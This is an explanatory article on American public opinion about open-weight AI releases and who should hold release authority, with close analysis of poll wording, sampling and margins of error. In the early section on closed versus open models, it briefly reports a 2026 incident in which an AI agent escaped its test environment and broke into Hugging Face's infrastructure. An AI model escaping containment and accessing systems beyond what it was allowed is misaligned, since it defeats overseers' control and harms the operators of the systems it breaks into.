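# Public opinion on who should decide whether powerful AI models are openly released

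## What is being decided, and what can a poll say about it?

A large AI model is stored mostly as a long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts billions of them until the model produces useful output, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can then run the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of very capable models, and about who should decide. Pollsters have begun asking the public about this.

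### Access through a server, and release for good

The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* places AI model releases on a spectrum from closed to open. People use a closed model through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's machines and get answers back. The developer can refuse a request, change the model or cut a customer off. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines and retrain it, though the training code and data usually stay private. Strictly, "open source" means that the training data and code are released along with the weights, as Lambert (2026) told a Harvard class in *Open Language Models*. Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about data required by the Open Source Initiative's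 definition. Most polls nevertheless use the phrase "open-source AI", and usually tell respondents only that anyone can use and change the model.

An incident in 2026 illustrates the practical difference between closed and open-weight models. An agent running on OpenAI's models escaped its test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to the American Action Forum, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but the model's safety guardrails blocked the work. It then ran an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai on its own machines, so its sensitive data stayed there. An attacker could have run the same model, and Z.ai could not have stopped them.

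Publication is also permanent. Once the file is out, copies sit on machines that the developer doesn't know about and can't reach. A safety fix reaches only users who choose to install it, and anyone can train a copy to stop refusing requests. People also build new models from the copies. Hugging Face hosts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the open family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They stayed off for 18 days, according to the R Street Institute's *Model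 Panic*. If Anthropic had published the weights a month earlier, it could not have switched the models off for everyone, because other people could already have been running their own copies.

The effect of one developer keeping a model closed depends on how soon another openly releases something as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla estimated the lag at about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to what a model could do if misused, but these figures suggest that keeping a single model closed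 delays open access to similar capabilities by months rather than years, unless developers in other countries hold back too.

### Who could hold the power

Release authority is the power to permit or forbid the publication of a model's weights. There are six main candidates for it:

- The developer, which decides about its models as it decides about its other products.
- A national government, acting through a ministry or the head of government's office.
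- An independent regulator, which applies a statute at arm's length from the politicians of the day, much as a drug agency rules on new medicines.
- A partnership of public and private bodies, for instance private auditors who test models against standards that officials helped to write.
- An international body, to which a number of states hand the decision by treaty.
- Nobody. The law gives no one the power to forbid publication, and whoever holds a copy of the weights may post it.

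The last option differs from the first because an employee who leaks the weights usurps the developer's authority if the developer has it, but breaks no rule about release if nobody does. The last option also has a constitutional version in the United States, where courts might treat weights as speech, in which case the government could forbid their publication only in narrow circumstances. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing regime regardless.

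The main practical argument for an international body is that a national government's reach is limited. The US government can give orders to Amazon but not to Moonshot AI, which had the stronger open model in December 2026. The Chinese government could give Moonshot orders, but an analysis in Tech Policy Press, an online journal, argues that it is embracing open models while putting equal emphasis on security and control, and hasn't yet decided how to balance them. That indecision is a reason to doubt that an international body will be created soon, since the states concerned would first have to agree on what they want.

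### Three questions that polls run together

Public debate, and a good deal of polling, treats the following as a single question:

1. Should developers release powerful models openly?
2. Should some body have to approve a release first?
3. Which body should that be?

Someone's view on whether a model's weights should be public doesn't settle whether they think release should require approval. Imagine a woman who runs a hospital's computer systems, and a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. She might want the weights public so the hospital can use the model without sending patient data to anyone, but want approval required first because nobody can take the weights back after release. Or she might want them public without any approval, because she thinks attackers will have something as good in three months and delay only hurts the people defending hospitals. If she thinks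 the model is too dangerous to publish, she might want mandatory approval so that no developer can publish it anyway. Or she might still oppose mandatory approval, because she fears a government veto over software more than one bad release.

All four positions are coherent, and someone who holds any of them could give any answer to the third question. A person who wants releases to require approval may trust a regulator, but not a president, to give it. Someone who opposes that requirement can still say who should decide if the legislature imposed it anyway.

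Commentators hold these positions too. One article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but also says the government should subject them to the same risk review as closed ones. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It objects to the president holding that power alone and in secret, and calls for mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

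A majority can support testing AI models before release without opposing open weights. Many respondents probably take "release" to mean a new version of a chatbot, which a company can withdraw the next day. People can also distrust AI companies without trusting the government. A poll therefore has to ask about each of these views separately to measure them.

### Who decides at the end of 2026

In the United States, developers decide by default whether to release their models openly. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that this period precedes release to "trusted partners", which comes before public release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. According to an analysis in Just Security, a national-security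 law journal, the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed one without a statutory basis, and the order invokes none.

In practice, the process has been less voluntary than the order's text suggests. The export-control letter to Anthropic came ten days after the order. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, and on July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress describes these steps together as licensing in all but name. The government finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers as unknown to outsiders.

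Three people familiar with the policy said the vetting would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jump. Open models were then weaker than the best closed ones, which may be why officials left them out. The exemption is still odd, because a company can withdraw a closed model but nobody can reverse the release of open weights.

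A stricter rule would face legal obstacles. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The politics are also unsettled. The administration has considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open models, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. On December 2, a software trade group was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

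On September 29 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) signed a White House accord that Trump called "morally binding" and that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described as industry self-regulation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. In December the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have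 no deadline for finishing their work. None of the four layers gives anyone outside a company a veto over publishing weights. Amazon and Moonshot AI, which made the two open models in Raschka's comparison, did not sign the accord.

### How to read a poll

A poll can show how many people in a population pick a given answer to a given question. It can't show whether a release is safe, and whether the public's preference for a body gives that body the right to decide is a question for political philosophy. A poll's results also depend on how the pollster ran it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey on the regulation of advanced AI, is a convenient example because it comes with a description of its methods.

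The institute questioned 1,007 likely voters in the United States on June 10 and 11, 2026. Many American adults don't vote, so the poll's percentages may not hold for adults as a whole.

The institute recruited its respondents through opt-in panels from a supplier called Cint. Opt-in panels consist of people who volunteered to take online surveys, whereas a probability panel recruits by random selection, say from a list of postal addresses, so every household has a known chance of being invited. Volunteers for online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than their neighbours, which could skew a poll about AI. In 2023 the institute paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions with the same wording, and the results were close. This is mildly reassuring, but YouGov also draws on volunteers, so the agreement can't rule out a bias that both panels share.

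A poll's sponsor matters mainly because it chooses the questions. The AI Policy Institute, whose report argues that voters want binding oversight, designed and administered this questionnaire itself. Readers should therefore check the exact wording, which the institute publishes in full, though its role doesn't make the answers false.

Weighting corrects known imbalances in a sample but makes the results less precise. Suppose half of a population lacks a university degree, but only 20 of 100 respondents lack one. The pollster counts each of those 20 as 2.5 people and each of the other 80 as 0.625, so that both groups add up to 50. Half of the weighted result then depends on 20 people. The effective sample size, meaning the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise, is roughly the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 100²/156.25,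 or 64. The AI Policy Institute weighted on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. This weighting can't correct for a trait that isn't on the list, such as enthusiasm for technology.

The margin of error lets a reader work out how much precision the weighting cost. For a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin on a share p is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It is widest when p is one half, where it comes to 0.98/√n, and pollsters usually quote that widest value. For 1,007 people it would be 3.1 points. The institute reports 4.2, and the difference presumably reflects the weights. Solving for n gives

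n = 0.98²/0.042² ≈ 0.96/0.042² ≈ 544.

The survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 544 people, a little over half the number who took part. (Because 4.2 is itself a rounded figure, anything from about 530 to 560 would fit.)

Leads and subgroup results have wider margins of error than the headline figure. If 45% choose one option and 40% another, an effective sample of 544 gives a margin of about 7.7 points on the gap between them, so a 5-point lead could easily be chance. The smallest subgroups in the institute's report contain roughly 200 people. If weighting reduces their effective size by the same proportion as the whole sample's, each has an effective sample of about 108 and a margin above 9 points. All of these margins cover only random sampling error, and they assume that the weighted sample behaves like a random one. That assumption may fail for an opt-in panel, and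 the margin of error doesn't include the error that would result.

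## What do people say when asked about open-source AI itself?

Pollsters have often asked the public about AI regulation but rarely about open release. Only two polls with published figures appear to have asked Americans about it directly, and both were sponsored by the AI Policy Institute, which favours binding oversight of AI companies. Opponents of open-sourcing powerful models outnumbered supporters by two to one in September 2023, and by nearly four to one in a later poll that almost certainly dates from May 2024. No pollster seems to have asked since, so both results are dated, though there is newer evidence on related matters such as exports and competition.

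### September 2023

YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online between September 2 and 6, 2023. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, a plurality (47%) opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models, 23% supported it, and 30% took neither side. The 24-point lead is too large to be chance, given the reported margin of error of 3.2 points.

*Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running catalogue by the research group AI Impacts, quotes the winning and losing answers as statements about whether "we should open source powerful AI models". It notes that respondents read brief arguments first. The catalogue runs to January 2024 and lists 45 surveys. It summarises dozens of questions on regulation, jobs and human extinction, but no other question on whether to release models openly.

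The institute said in a note under the results that it had simplified the question, with a slight loss of precision, because it expected that most respondents would not know what weights were.

The loss may be more than slight, because someone who hears "open source" may think of a web browser, whose maintainers can fix a flaw for nearly everyone with an automatic update. That person would have no reason to expect that developers permanently lose control of the copies when they openly release an AI model. They could then be too relaxed about open release, or oppose it for reasons unrelated to permanence.

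Ipsos used the word "weights" in a poll of 1,000 people in July 2023, shortly after several AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. One question described weights as "the most important part of an AI system" and asked about companies investing in security to protect them. AI Impacts reports that 72% supported this and 16% opposed it, so most people gave an opinion even though the question mentioned weights. But the question was about theft, and a company that plans to release a model openly may still want to protect its weights until then, so the 72% did not necessarily oppose open release.

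### The poll of May 3

The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* questioned 1,053 people through web panels on May 3 and reported a margin of error of 4.9 points. The document gives no year, but 2024 is a fairly safe inference. It can't be earlier, because the institute describes its September 2023 poll as its second. One question also refers to chip export controls that the Biden administration had implemented "last year", which fits the controls of October 2023.

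The questionnaire told respondents that open-source models are ones whose code is public, so that anyone can use and alter them. It then gave a case for each side. Supporters, it explained, believe that public access democratises AI and spreads its power and benefits widely, where a few entities would otherwise hold them. Opponents believe that the models are becoming dangerous, that bad actors could use them to build biological weapons or spread propaganda, and that powerful models need controls. The two cases are about equally long, though biological weapons are a good deal more vivid than democratisation. Respondents then said whether "we" should open source powerful AI models:

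| Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 15% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| No | 56% | 48% | 48% | 74% |
| Don't know | 29% | 27% | 37% | 21% |

Opponents outnumbered supporters in every group, by about two to one among Democrats and about fifteen to one among Republicans. The institute does not report the size of each group. If the three groups were roughly equal, each had an effective sample of about 130, and the 20-point gap between Democratic and Republican support is nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

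The only argument for openness in this question concerned the concentration of power. It left out privacy, cost, and defenders' need for a model that no supplier can switch off. In the sample, 73% agreed that tech executives can't be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves, and 56% opposed open release. At least 29% (73 + 56 − 100) therefore distrusted the executives but opposed open release, even though the argument about power might be expected to appeal to them.

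### Did support fall?

Support went from 23% to 15% in about eight months. By the formula that gave 544 for the institute's 2026 survey, the two margins of error imply effective samples of about 940 and 400. (The weights in the May poll were costly: its 1,053 respondents were worth fewer than half that number.) The standard error of the difference between the two shares is then

√(0.23 × 0.77/940 + 0.15 × 0.85/400) ≈ 0.0225,

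or 2.25 points. The 8-point fall is about 3.5 times that. If opinion had not moved and the polls had differed only by the luck of the draw, a gap this large would turn up about once in a thousand pairs of polls, or less often. Opposition rose by 9 points, about 3 standard errors, while the undecided share hardly changed, at 30% and then 29%.

So something other than sampling error probably explains the difference between the two results, but opinion may not have changed. The 2023 respondents were voters supplied by YouGov, while the May sample came from unnamed web panels and the institute describes its members only as respondents. The institute weighted the May sample by education, gender, race, past vote and how attentively people took the survey, but not by age. The answer options were nearly the same in both polls, but the arguments that came before them may have differed.

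The order of the questions could matter too. Just before the open-source question in May, respondents read about restricting Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, and then that terrorists might use American models for cyber and biological attacks. This may have made them more likely to think of an open model as a weapon. Two polls that differ in this many ways can't establish a trend, and a range summarises opinion in that period better than a single number does, with roughly 15% to 23% in favour and 47% to 56% against.

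### Free speech and political bias

In July 2024 the institute tested a different argument for openness, one popular on the American right at the time. JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, had presented open source as a remedy for political bias in AI. *What voters want on AI from Trump*, a POLITICO newsletter (Robertson, 2024), reported the results. Nearly 1,000 respondents chose between more secure models that guard against Chinese competition and less secure models that might protect free speech, and they preferred the more secure models by 43 points. Only 31% agreed with Vance about open source and bias, and the newsletter's phrasing suggests that this was 31% of Trump voters, the group most likely to side with him.

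Robertson took the 43-point margin as a sign that few people accept the free-speech argument for open-source AI, but the options were too unbalanced to support that conclusion well. The question paired free speech with insecurity, so people who believed a model could be both open and secure had no option that matched their view. It also mentioned China, and the same respondents had favored keeping Americans safe from AI over staying ahead of China by 15 points. The answer on bias is better evidence because that question named open source.

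### Selling to adversaries

The May questionnaire also asked whether Congress should make it illegal to export powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries, and 64% said yes and 13% no. The AI Policy Institute's late June 2024 poll of 1,040 people, reported by TIME, found 63% and 14%. In January 2025 the institute's *AIPI Toplines* repeated the May wording exactly with 1,228 people and found 63% and 15%. These differences are well within the margins of error. A separate poll covered by Axios (2024) found that 62% of adults favoured banning exports of AI products to hostile countries, so the level of support doesn't seem to depend on the institute's phrasing.

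Most people who said yes to export controls were probably thinking of sales, so their answers are probably a poor measure of opinion on open weights. The two issues are closely linked, since publishing a model's weights makes them available abroad, and a strict ban on exporting a model would therefore rule out publishing it. But the questionnaire only hinted at this link, by listing among the objections to export controls that they would be hard to enforce without threatening open-source models. The other objections were harm to innovation, the burden on small companies and a higher cost of AI.

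In May, 64% of the sample wanted the export ban and 56% opposed open release, so at least about 8% wanted the ban without opposing open release. Someone might also oppose open release without wanting the ban, because they fear what criminals at home would do with a public model but do not object to a company selling supervised access abroad.

Total support for the ban held steady, but Republican support fell from 76% in May to 73% in June and 66% in January, while Democratic support stayed within a few points of 60%. Over the same months, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI dropped from 73% to 53%, and the Democratic share fell from 53% to 48%. Republicans may have become less worried about AI after Trump won the election, or the May sample may have included unusually worried Republicans. Either way, the wide party gap on open-sourcing in the May poll is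 a poor guide to how the parties would divide today.

Worry about adversaries has lasted. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that in June 2026, two-thirds of 1,023 likely voters said keeping powerful AI away from America's adversaries mattered more than faster innovation, while 21% put innovation first. The poll was mainly about chip sales, however, and a respondent could want chips kept out of China but still be glad to download a Chinese model.

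### What pollsters have asked since 2025

In 2023 and 2024, the question of whether to open-source powerful models was largely about what American companies should do with their next product. By March 2026, however, most Chinese labs were publishing their weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), which was written for a commission that advises Congress on China. In July, the success of a new Kimi model revived efforts inside the Trump administration to ban Chinese open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). That month, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other American companies signed a public letter supporting open models, Fortune (2026) reported.

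A pollster today would have to separate at least two questions that the older wording combines. One is whether American developers should publish their strongest models, and another is whether Americans should be free to use models that Chinese developers have already published. A person could easily say no to the first and yes to the second.

No public poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to ask about either explicitly. The closest is a YouGov survey of 1,275 adults for the Little Tech Association, a new lobby for smaller technology companies that had just written to the government against a ban on Chinese open models. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that 71% thought large companies had too much power and 68% wanted agencies to use antitrust law against them, but none of the findings it reports concern open models. That may be because YouGov finished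 its interviews on July 13, around when the new Kimi model appeared and before the argument about a ban intensified.

Other industry polls have asked about competition, again without mentioning openness. In June 2025 Morning Consult polled 2,065 registered voters for TechNet (2025), a trade group of technology companies, and 69% agreed that a patchwork of state laws would entrench the big AI developers and hurt small ones. In November, another TechNet (2025) poll of 1,978 registered voters found that 69% thought a single national standard was important so that start-ups could compete. TechNet was arguing for federal rules over state ones. Advocates of open weights also worry about a few dominant companies, but the May 2024 poll suggests that these majorities should not be read as support for open release. Its respondents read the concentration argument immediately before they answered, and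 15% favoured open release.

Several surveys do ask about open or Chinese models but sample somebody other than the public:

- Public First, a British research firm, surveyed businesses about open-source AI for Meta, then a leading publisher of open models, as Drummond describes.
- Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, surveyed more than 1,000 AI users in 2025. Jiang, in *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, reports that 71% of the American respondents and 87% of those in the European Union were willing to use Chinese models.
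- A poll of AI experts, which *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites, found them split on banning future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction.

In the survey of users, more than half of the American and European respondents said they would use a Chinese model only if it ran on infrastructure outside China. A company outside China can offer that without the developer's help only if the weights are public. These respondents therefore wanted something that open release makes possible, whether or not they would support "open source" in the abstract. They already used AI and had an interest in cheap models, so their answers can't be generalized to the whole population.

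Public polls on Chinese AI have mostly been about which country is ahead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 thought China was more advanced than the United States, 12% thought the reverse, and a third weren't sure. Public First put a similar question to more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that China did better on capability than on trust. Neither result shows whether respondents would allow other people to run Chinese models at home.

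CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, published a poll on open-source AI in July 2026. In the headline of *막을 수 없는 오픈소스의 거센 흐름* (2026), CGTN calls open source an unstoppable current and says no blockade can reverse the change it has brought. That is the Chinese government's position, and a poll that a state broadcaster runs to support it is weak evidence of public opinion.

A new poll on Chinese open models would be difficult because many people have not heard of them. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of 1,690 American adults recognised ChatGPT and 31% recognised DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese maker of open models. The pollster would have to explain what such a model is before asking what to do about it, and the answers would depend heavily on the explanation.

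### Who is "we"?

In the May poll, 56% answered no to "Should we open source powerful AI models?" The question doesn't define "we", which could mean the companies that build the models, the American government, or society at large. Under each reading, a "no" expresses a different opinion about who should decide on release.

Respondents who said no may want companies to withhold models voluntarily, Congress to ban their publication, or a regulator to judge each model on its merits. Those who said yes could likewise want the law to protect open release or just hope that companies choose it.

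This limits what an advocate of a ban can conclude from the result. If nobody who said "yes" or "don't know" wants the law to prohibit open release, about nine in ten of those who said "no" would have to want a ban for it to have majority support (50/56 ≈ 0.89). That is possible, but nobody asked them whether they did. On the same assumption, the September 2023 poll couldn't show majority support for a ban, since only 47% were opposed.

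We can't assume that people who reject open release want the government to prevent it. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked American adults who should determine the development of the most advanced systems, their top choices included international scientific organisations as well as national regulators. In the Little Tech Association's poll, nearly half of respondents trusted none of the listed institutions to manage AI. The list included small businesses, Congress and the Trump administration.

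## Do Americans want government approval before release?

Large majorities of Americans want AI models checked before release. In January 2025, most respondents even chose a rule barring companies from releasing a model until a government board had certified it. But these questions were about AI models in general, and applying the answers to models that anyone can download assumes people would answer the same way about those.

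### From voluntary tests to a veto

Proposals for checking models before release differ mainly in what happens if a company refuses or a model does badly. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Voluntary testing: the company decides whether to test and what to do about the results.
2. Required testing: the law makes the company test, but doesn't necessarily stop it from releasing a model that does badly.
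3. Required review: somebody outside the company examines the model first. Polls often leave out whether the reviewer can block the release.
4. Certification: the company may not release the model until a named body agrees.

In two 2026 polls, most voters preferred required testing or review of AI to voluntary measures. Morning Consult polled 750 Republican voters in May for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. The AI Policy Institute found in June that likely voters of all parties preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

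The same June survey asked about individual proposals. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support and 13% opposition, and a formal review process before release had 65% support and 19% opposition. Support was higher in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), where 89% of adults favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 11% opposed it. Those figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no "not sure" option. If the undecided respondents in the AI Policy Institute's survey had split like the rest, support for a formal review would have been about 77% (65/84) instead of 65%. The missing option therefore probably explains some of the difference but not all of it, and the promise of an "independent" reviewer may explain some of the rest.

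Many people would also let the government stop a release once it knows of a danger. In Verasight's survey, 80% supported federal authority to block a system found to pose a risk. ARI asked Republican voters to suppose that national security experts had identified a serious cyber or biological threat, and 81% said the government should be able to delay release until the risks were addressed. This power is weaker than certification, which would hold a model back until the company had satisfied the certifying body. If the government has to find a danger before it can act, a model that nobody has examined could still be released.

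ARI also asked how the government should approach "risky AI systems". Half of the Republican voters chose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines, 41% said the government must approve systems as safe before release, and 9% chose neither. The first two options overlap, since a company can't sell a new drug if the FDA rejects it. The split between them is therefore not very informative, but 91% chose one or the other. The comparison with drugs was in the news at the time. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1 Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had used it to describe the vetting the administration was considering.

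### A certificate from a government board

The AI Policy Institute tested certification most directly in its survey of 1,228 people from January 19 to 21, 2025. The margin of error was 3.5 points, which implies an effective sample of about 780. Respondents chose between three approaches, two at a time:

- Under "no regulation", the developers of AI systems would face no new rules, and the law would hold users responsible for illegal uses.
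- Under a "ban", it would be illegal for the time being to build systems larger than existing ones, until further research proved that they would be safe.
- Under "safety mandates", companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. They could release a model only "once a government oversight board certifies they have properly accounted for extreme risks", such as its use to make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks.

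Respondents preferred safety mandates to no regulation by 73% to 7%, and to the ban by 58% to 20%. They also preferred the ban to no regulation, by 48% to 18%, but 34% weren't sure. Only about a fifth were unsure when safety mandates were one of the options, so presumably some of the people who couldn't choose between the ban and no regulation were willing to back safety mandates.

The option combined safety standards with a board that had a veto, and the institute didn't offer standards without a board. Someone who liked the standards but disliked the board would still have picked that option over no rules or a ban.

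In June 2026 the institute ran similar pairings, but its report describes a standards option with required safeguards and no certifying board. That option beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and a ban by 66% to 21%. Support for the two rival options was almost the same as in 2025, which suggests that the board hadn't pushed many people towards them. Support for the standards was 5 and 8 points higher, respectively, without the board, and fewer people were undecided, so the board may have made some people hesitate. The comparison is rough because the surveys were seventeen months apart and the June sample consisted of likely voters. Many respondents in 2025 may also have paid little attention to the sentence about certification.

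The 2025 question mentioned the dangers a board would guard against, but not the delay, expense or political interference it might cause. A University of Maryland survey presented those objections to respondents.

### The Maryland survey

The university's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between July 30 and August 7, 2025. In its surveys, respondents read a briefing and arguments on both sides before they decide. Experts from each side reviewed the material to make sure it was accurate and balanced and contained the strongest arguments.

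The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the full questionnaire. The briefing explained what AI programs do and listed benefits, such as earlier detection of tumours, and harms, such as biased decisions and stolen data. It then explained that a government can either act after a product has harmed someone or try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs.

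The proposal was to test new AI programs that make decisions with significant effects on people, such as who gets a loan, a job, government benefits or insurance cover for a medical treatment. The government, or an independent tester it had verified, would check whether a program followed regulations and best practices, protected data and avoided unintended bias. A program that failed would not be approved for general use, so the proposal amounts to certification.

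Respondents then rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it, in alternation:

| Argument for | Convincing | Argument against | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs and chemicals | 83% | Government should wait for evidence of a problem, since caution hurts innovation | 60% |
| Companies cut corners to get to market first | 84% | Industry moves faster than government and already tests its products | 64% |
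| AI errors have done irreversible harm, for instance through false accusations of fraud | 84% | Existing laws already make companies liable | 62% |
| Companies have used AI to exploit their customers | 82% | Companies that harm customers lose them | 59% |
| AI can treat minorities, older people and women worse | 77% | Federal officials would gain too much power and add their own bias | 69% |

Every argument convinced a majority, but the weakest argument for the proposal convinced 8 percentage points more people than the strongest argument against it. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. Since 69% found the argument about officials' power convincing, at least 48% of the sample (69 + 79 − 100) found it convincing but still favoured the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 10, 70% rated the proposal above 5, the point labelled "just tolerable", so at least 9% of the sample favoured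 the proposal but rated it no higher than "just tolerable".

Support had been 81% in March 2024, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 2-point difference is well within sampling error. The 2025 briefing may have raised support for the proposal by comparing AI tests to drug tests twice before respondents read any arguments. They read the objection that these programs are "nothing like new drugs" only later.

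The survey has a more serious limitation as evidence about open weights, because it concerned AI that makes decisions about people's lives, not general models that anyone can download. Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model and adapts it to assess loan applications. Under the proposal, the bank's program would have to pass a test before the bank could use it, but the model's developer wouldn't have needed permission to publish the weights. Someone who wants the government to regulate how people use AI but not the publication of models could therefore have fully supported the proposal. The tests also covered bias, privacy and security, while the usual worry about open weights is that criminals or terrorists will misuse them. The program's other domestic proposals, on audits, disclosure of training data and deepfakes, didn't deal with the publication of models either.

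### Safety standards in the polls of 2026

Most national polls in 2026 asked about safeguards more broadly. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported requiring companies that develop AI to meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 people from September 24 to 27, just before the White House announced its voluntary accord with six AI companies.

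*AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story on the poll that Claims Journal published on October 1, described the requirement as independent safety "benchmarks". A company has to meet a standard, but a benchmark in AI is usually a set of test problems that gives a model a score, and a company can release a model with a bad score. But Quinnipiac's question didn't specify who would write the standards, whether a company would have to meet them before release, or what would happen if it didn't, so supporters of certification and supporters of fines after the fact could both have said yes.

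In the poll, 30% of respondents also said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted the companies to slow down. But 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China.

Several other polls asked people to weigh safety against speed or innovation, and safety won comfortably each time:

- In a 2025 Gallup survey described by Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed.
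- In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and 19% the reverse, according to Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.
- In April 2026 a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, as Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports for the polling firm Change Research.

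Three polls from autumn 2026 are even less specific. In an AP-NORC poll, eight in ten adults said the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that two-thirds of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a Harvard and Harris survey in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The last result comes closest to naming a regulator, but an agency can regulate an industry without approving each product, as the agencies that enforce advertising law do.

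### Democrats and Republicans

The parties hardly differ on specific checks before release, but the gap is much wider when pollsters ask whether there should be more regulation or whether the government has done enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), based on a probability panel surveyed in June and July 2026, has the widest gap here.

| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
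|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety testing before release (AI Policy Institute, 2026) | 72% | – | 72% |
| Require formal review before release (AI Policy Institute, 2026) | 64% | – | 66% |
| Prefer certification to no regulation (AI Policy Institute, 2025) | 74% | 70% | 74% |
| Prefer certification to a temporary ban (AI Policy Institute, 2025) | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Test decision-making AI before use (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) | 81% | 63% | 84% |
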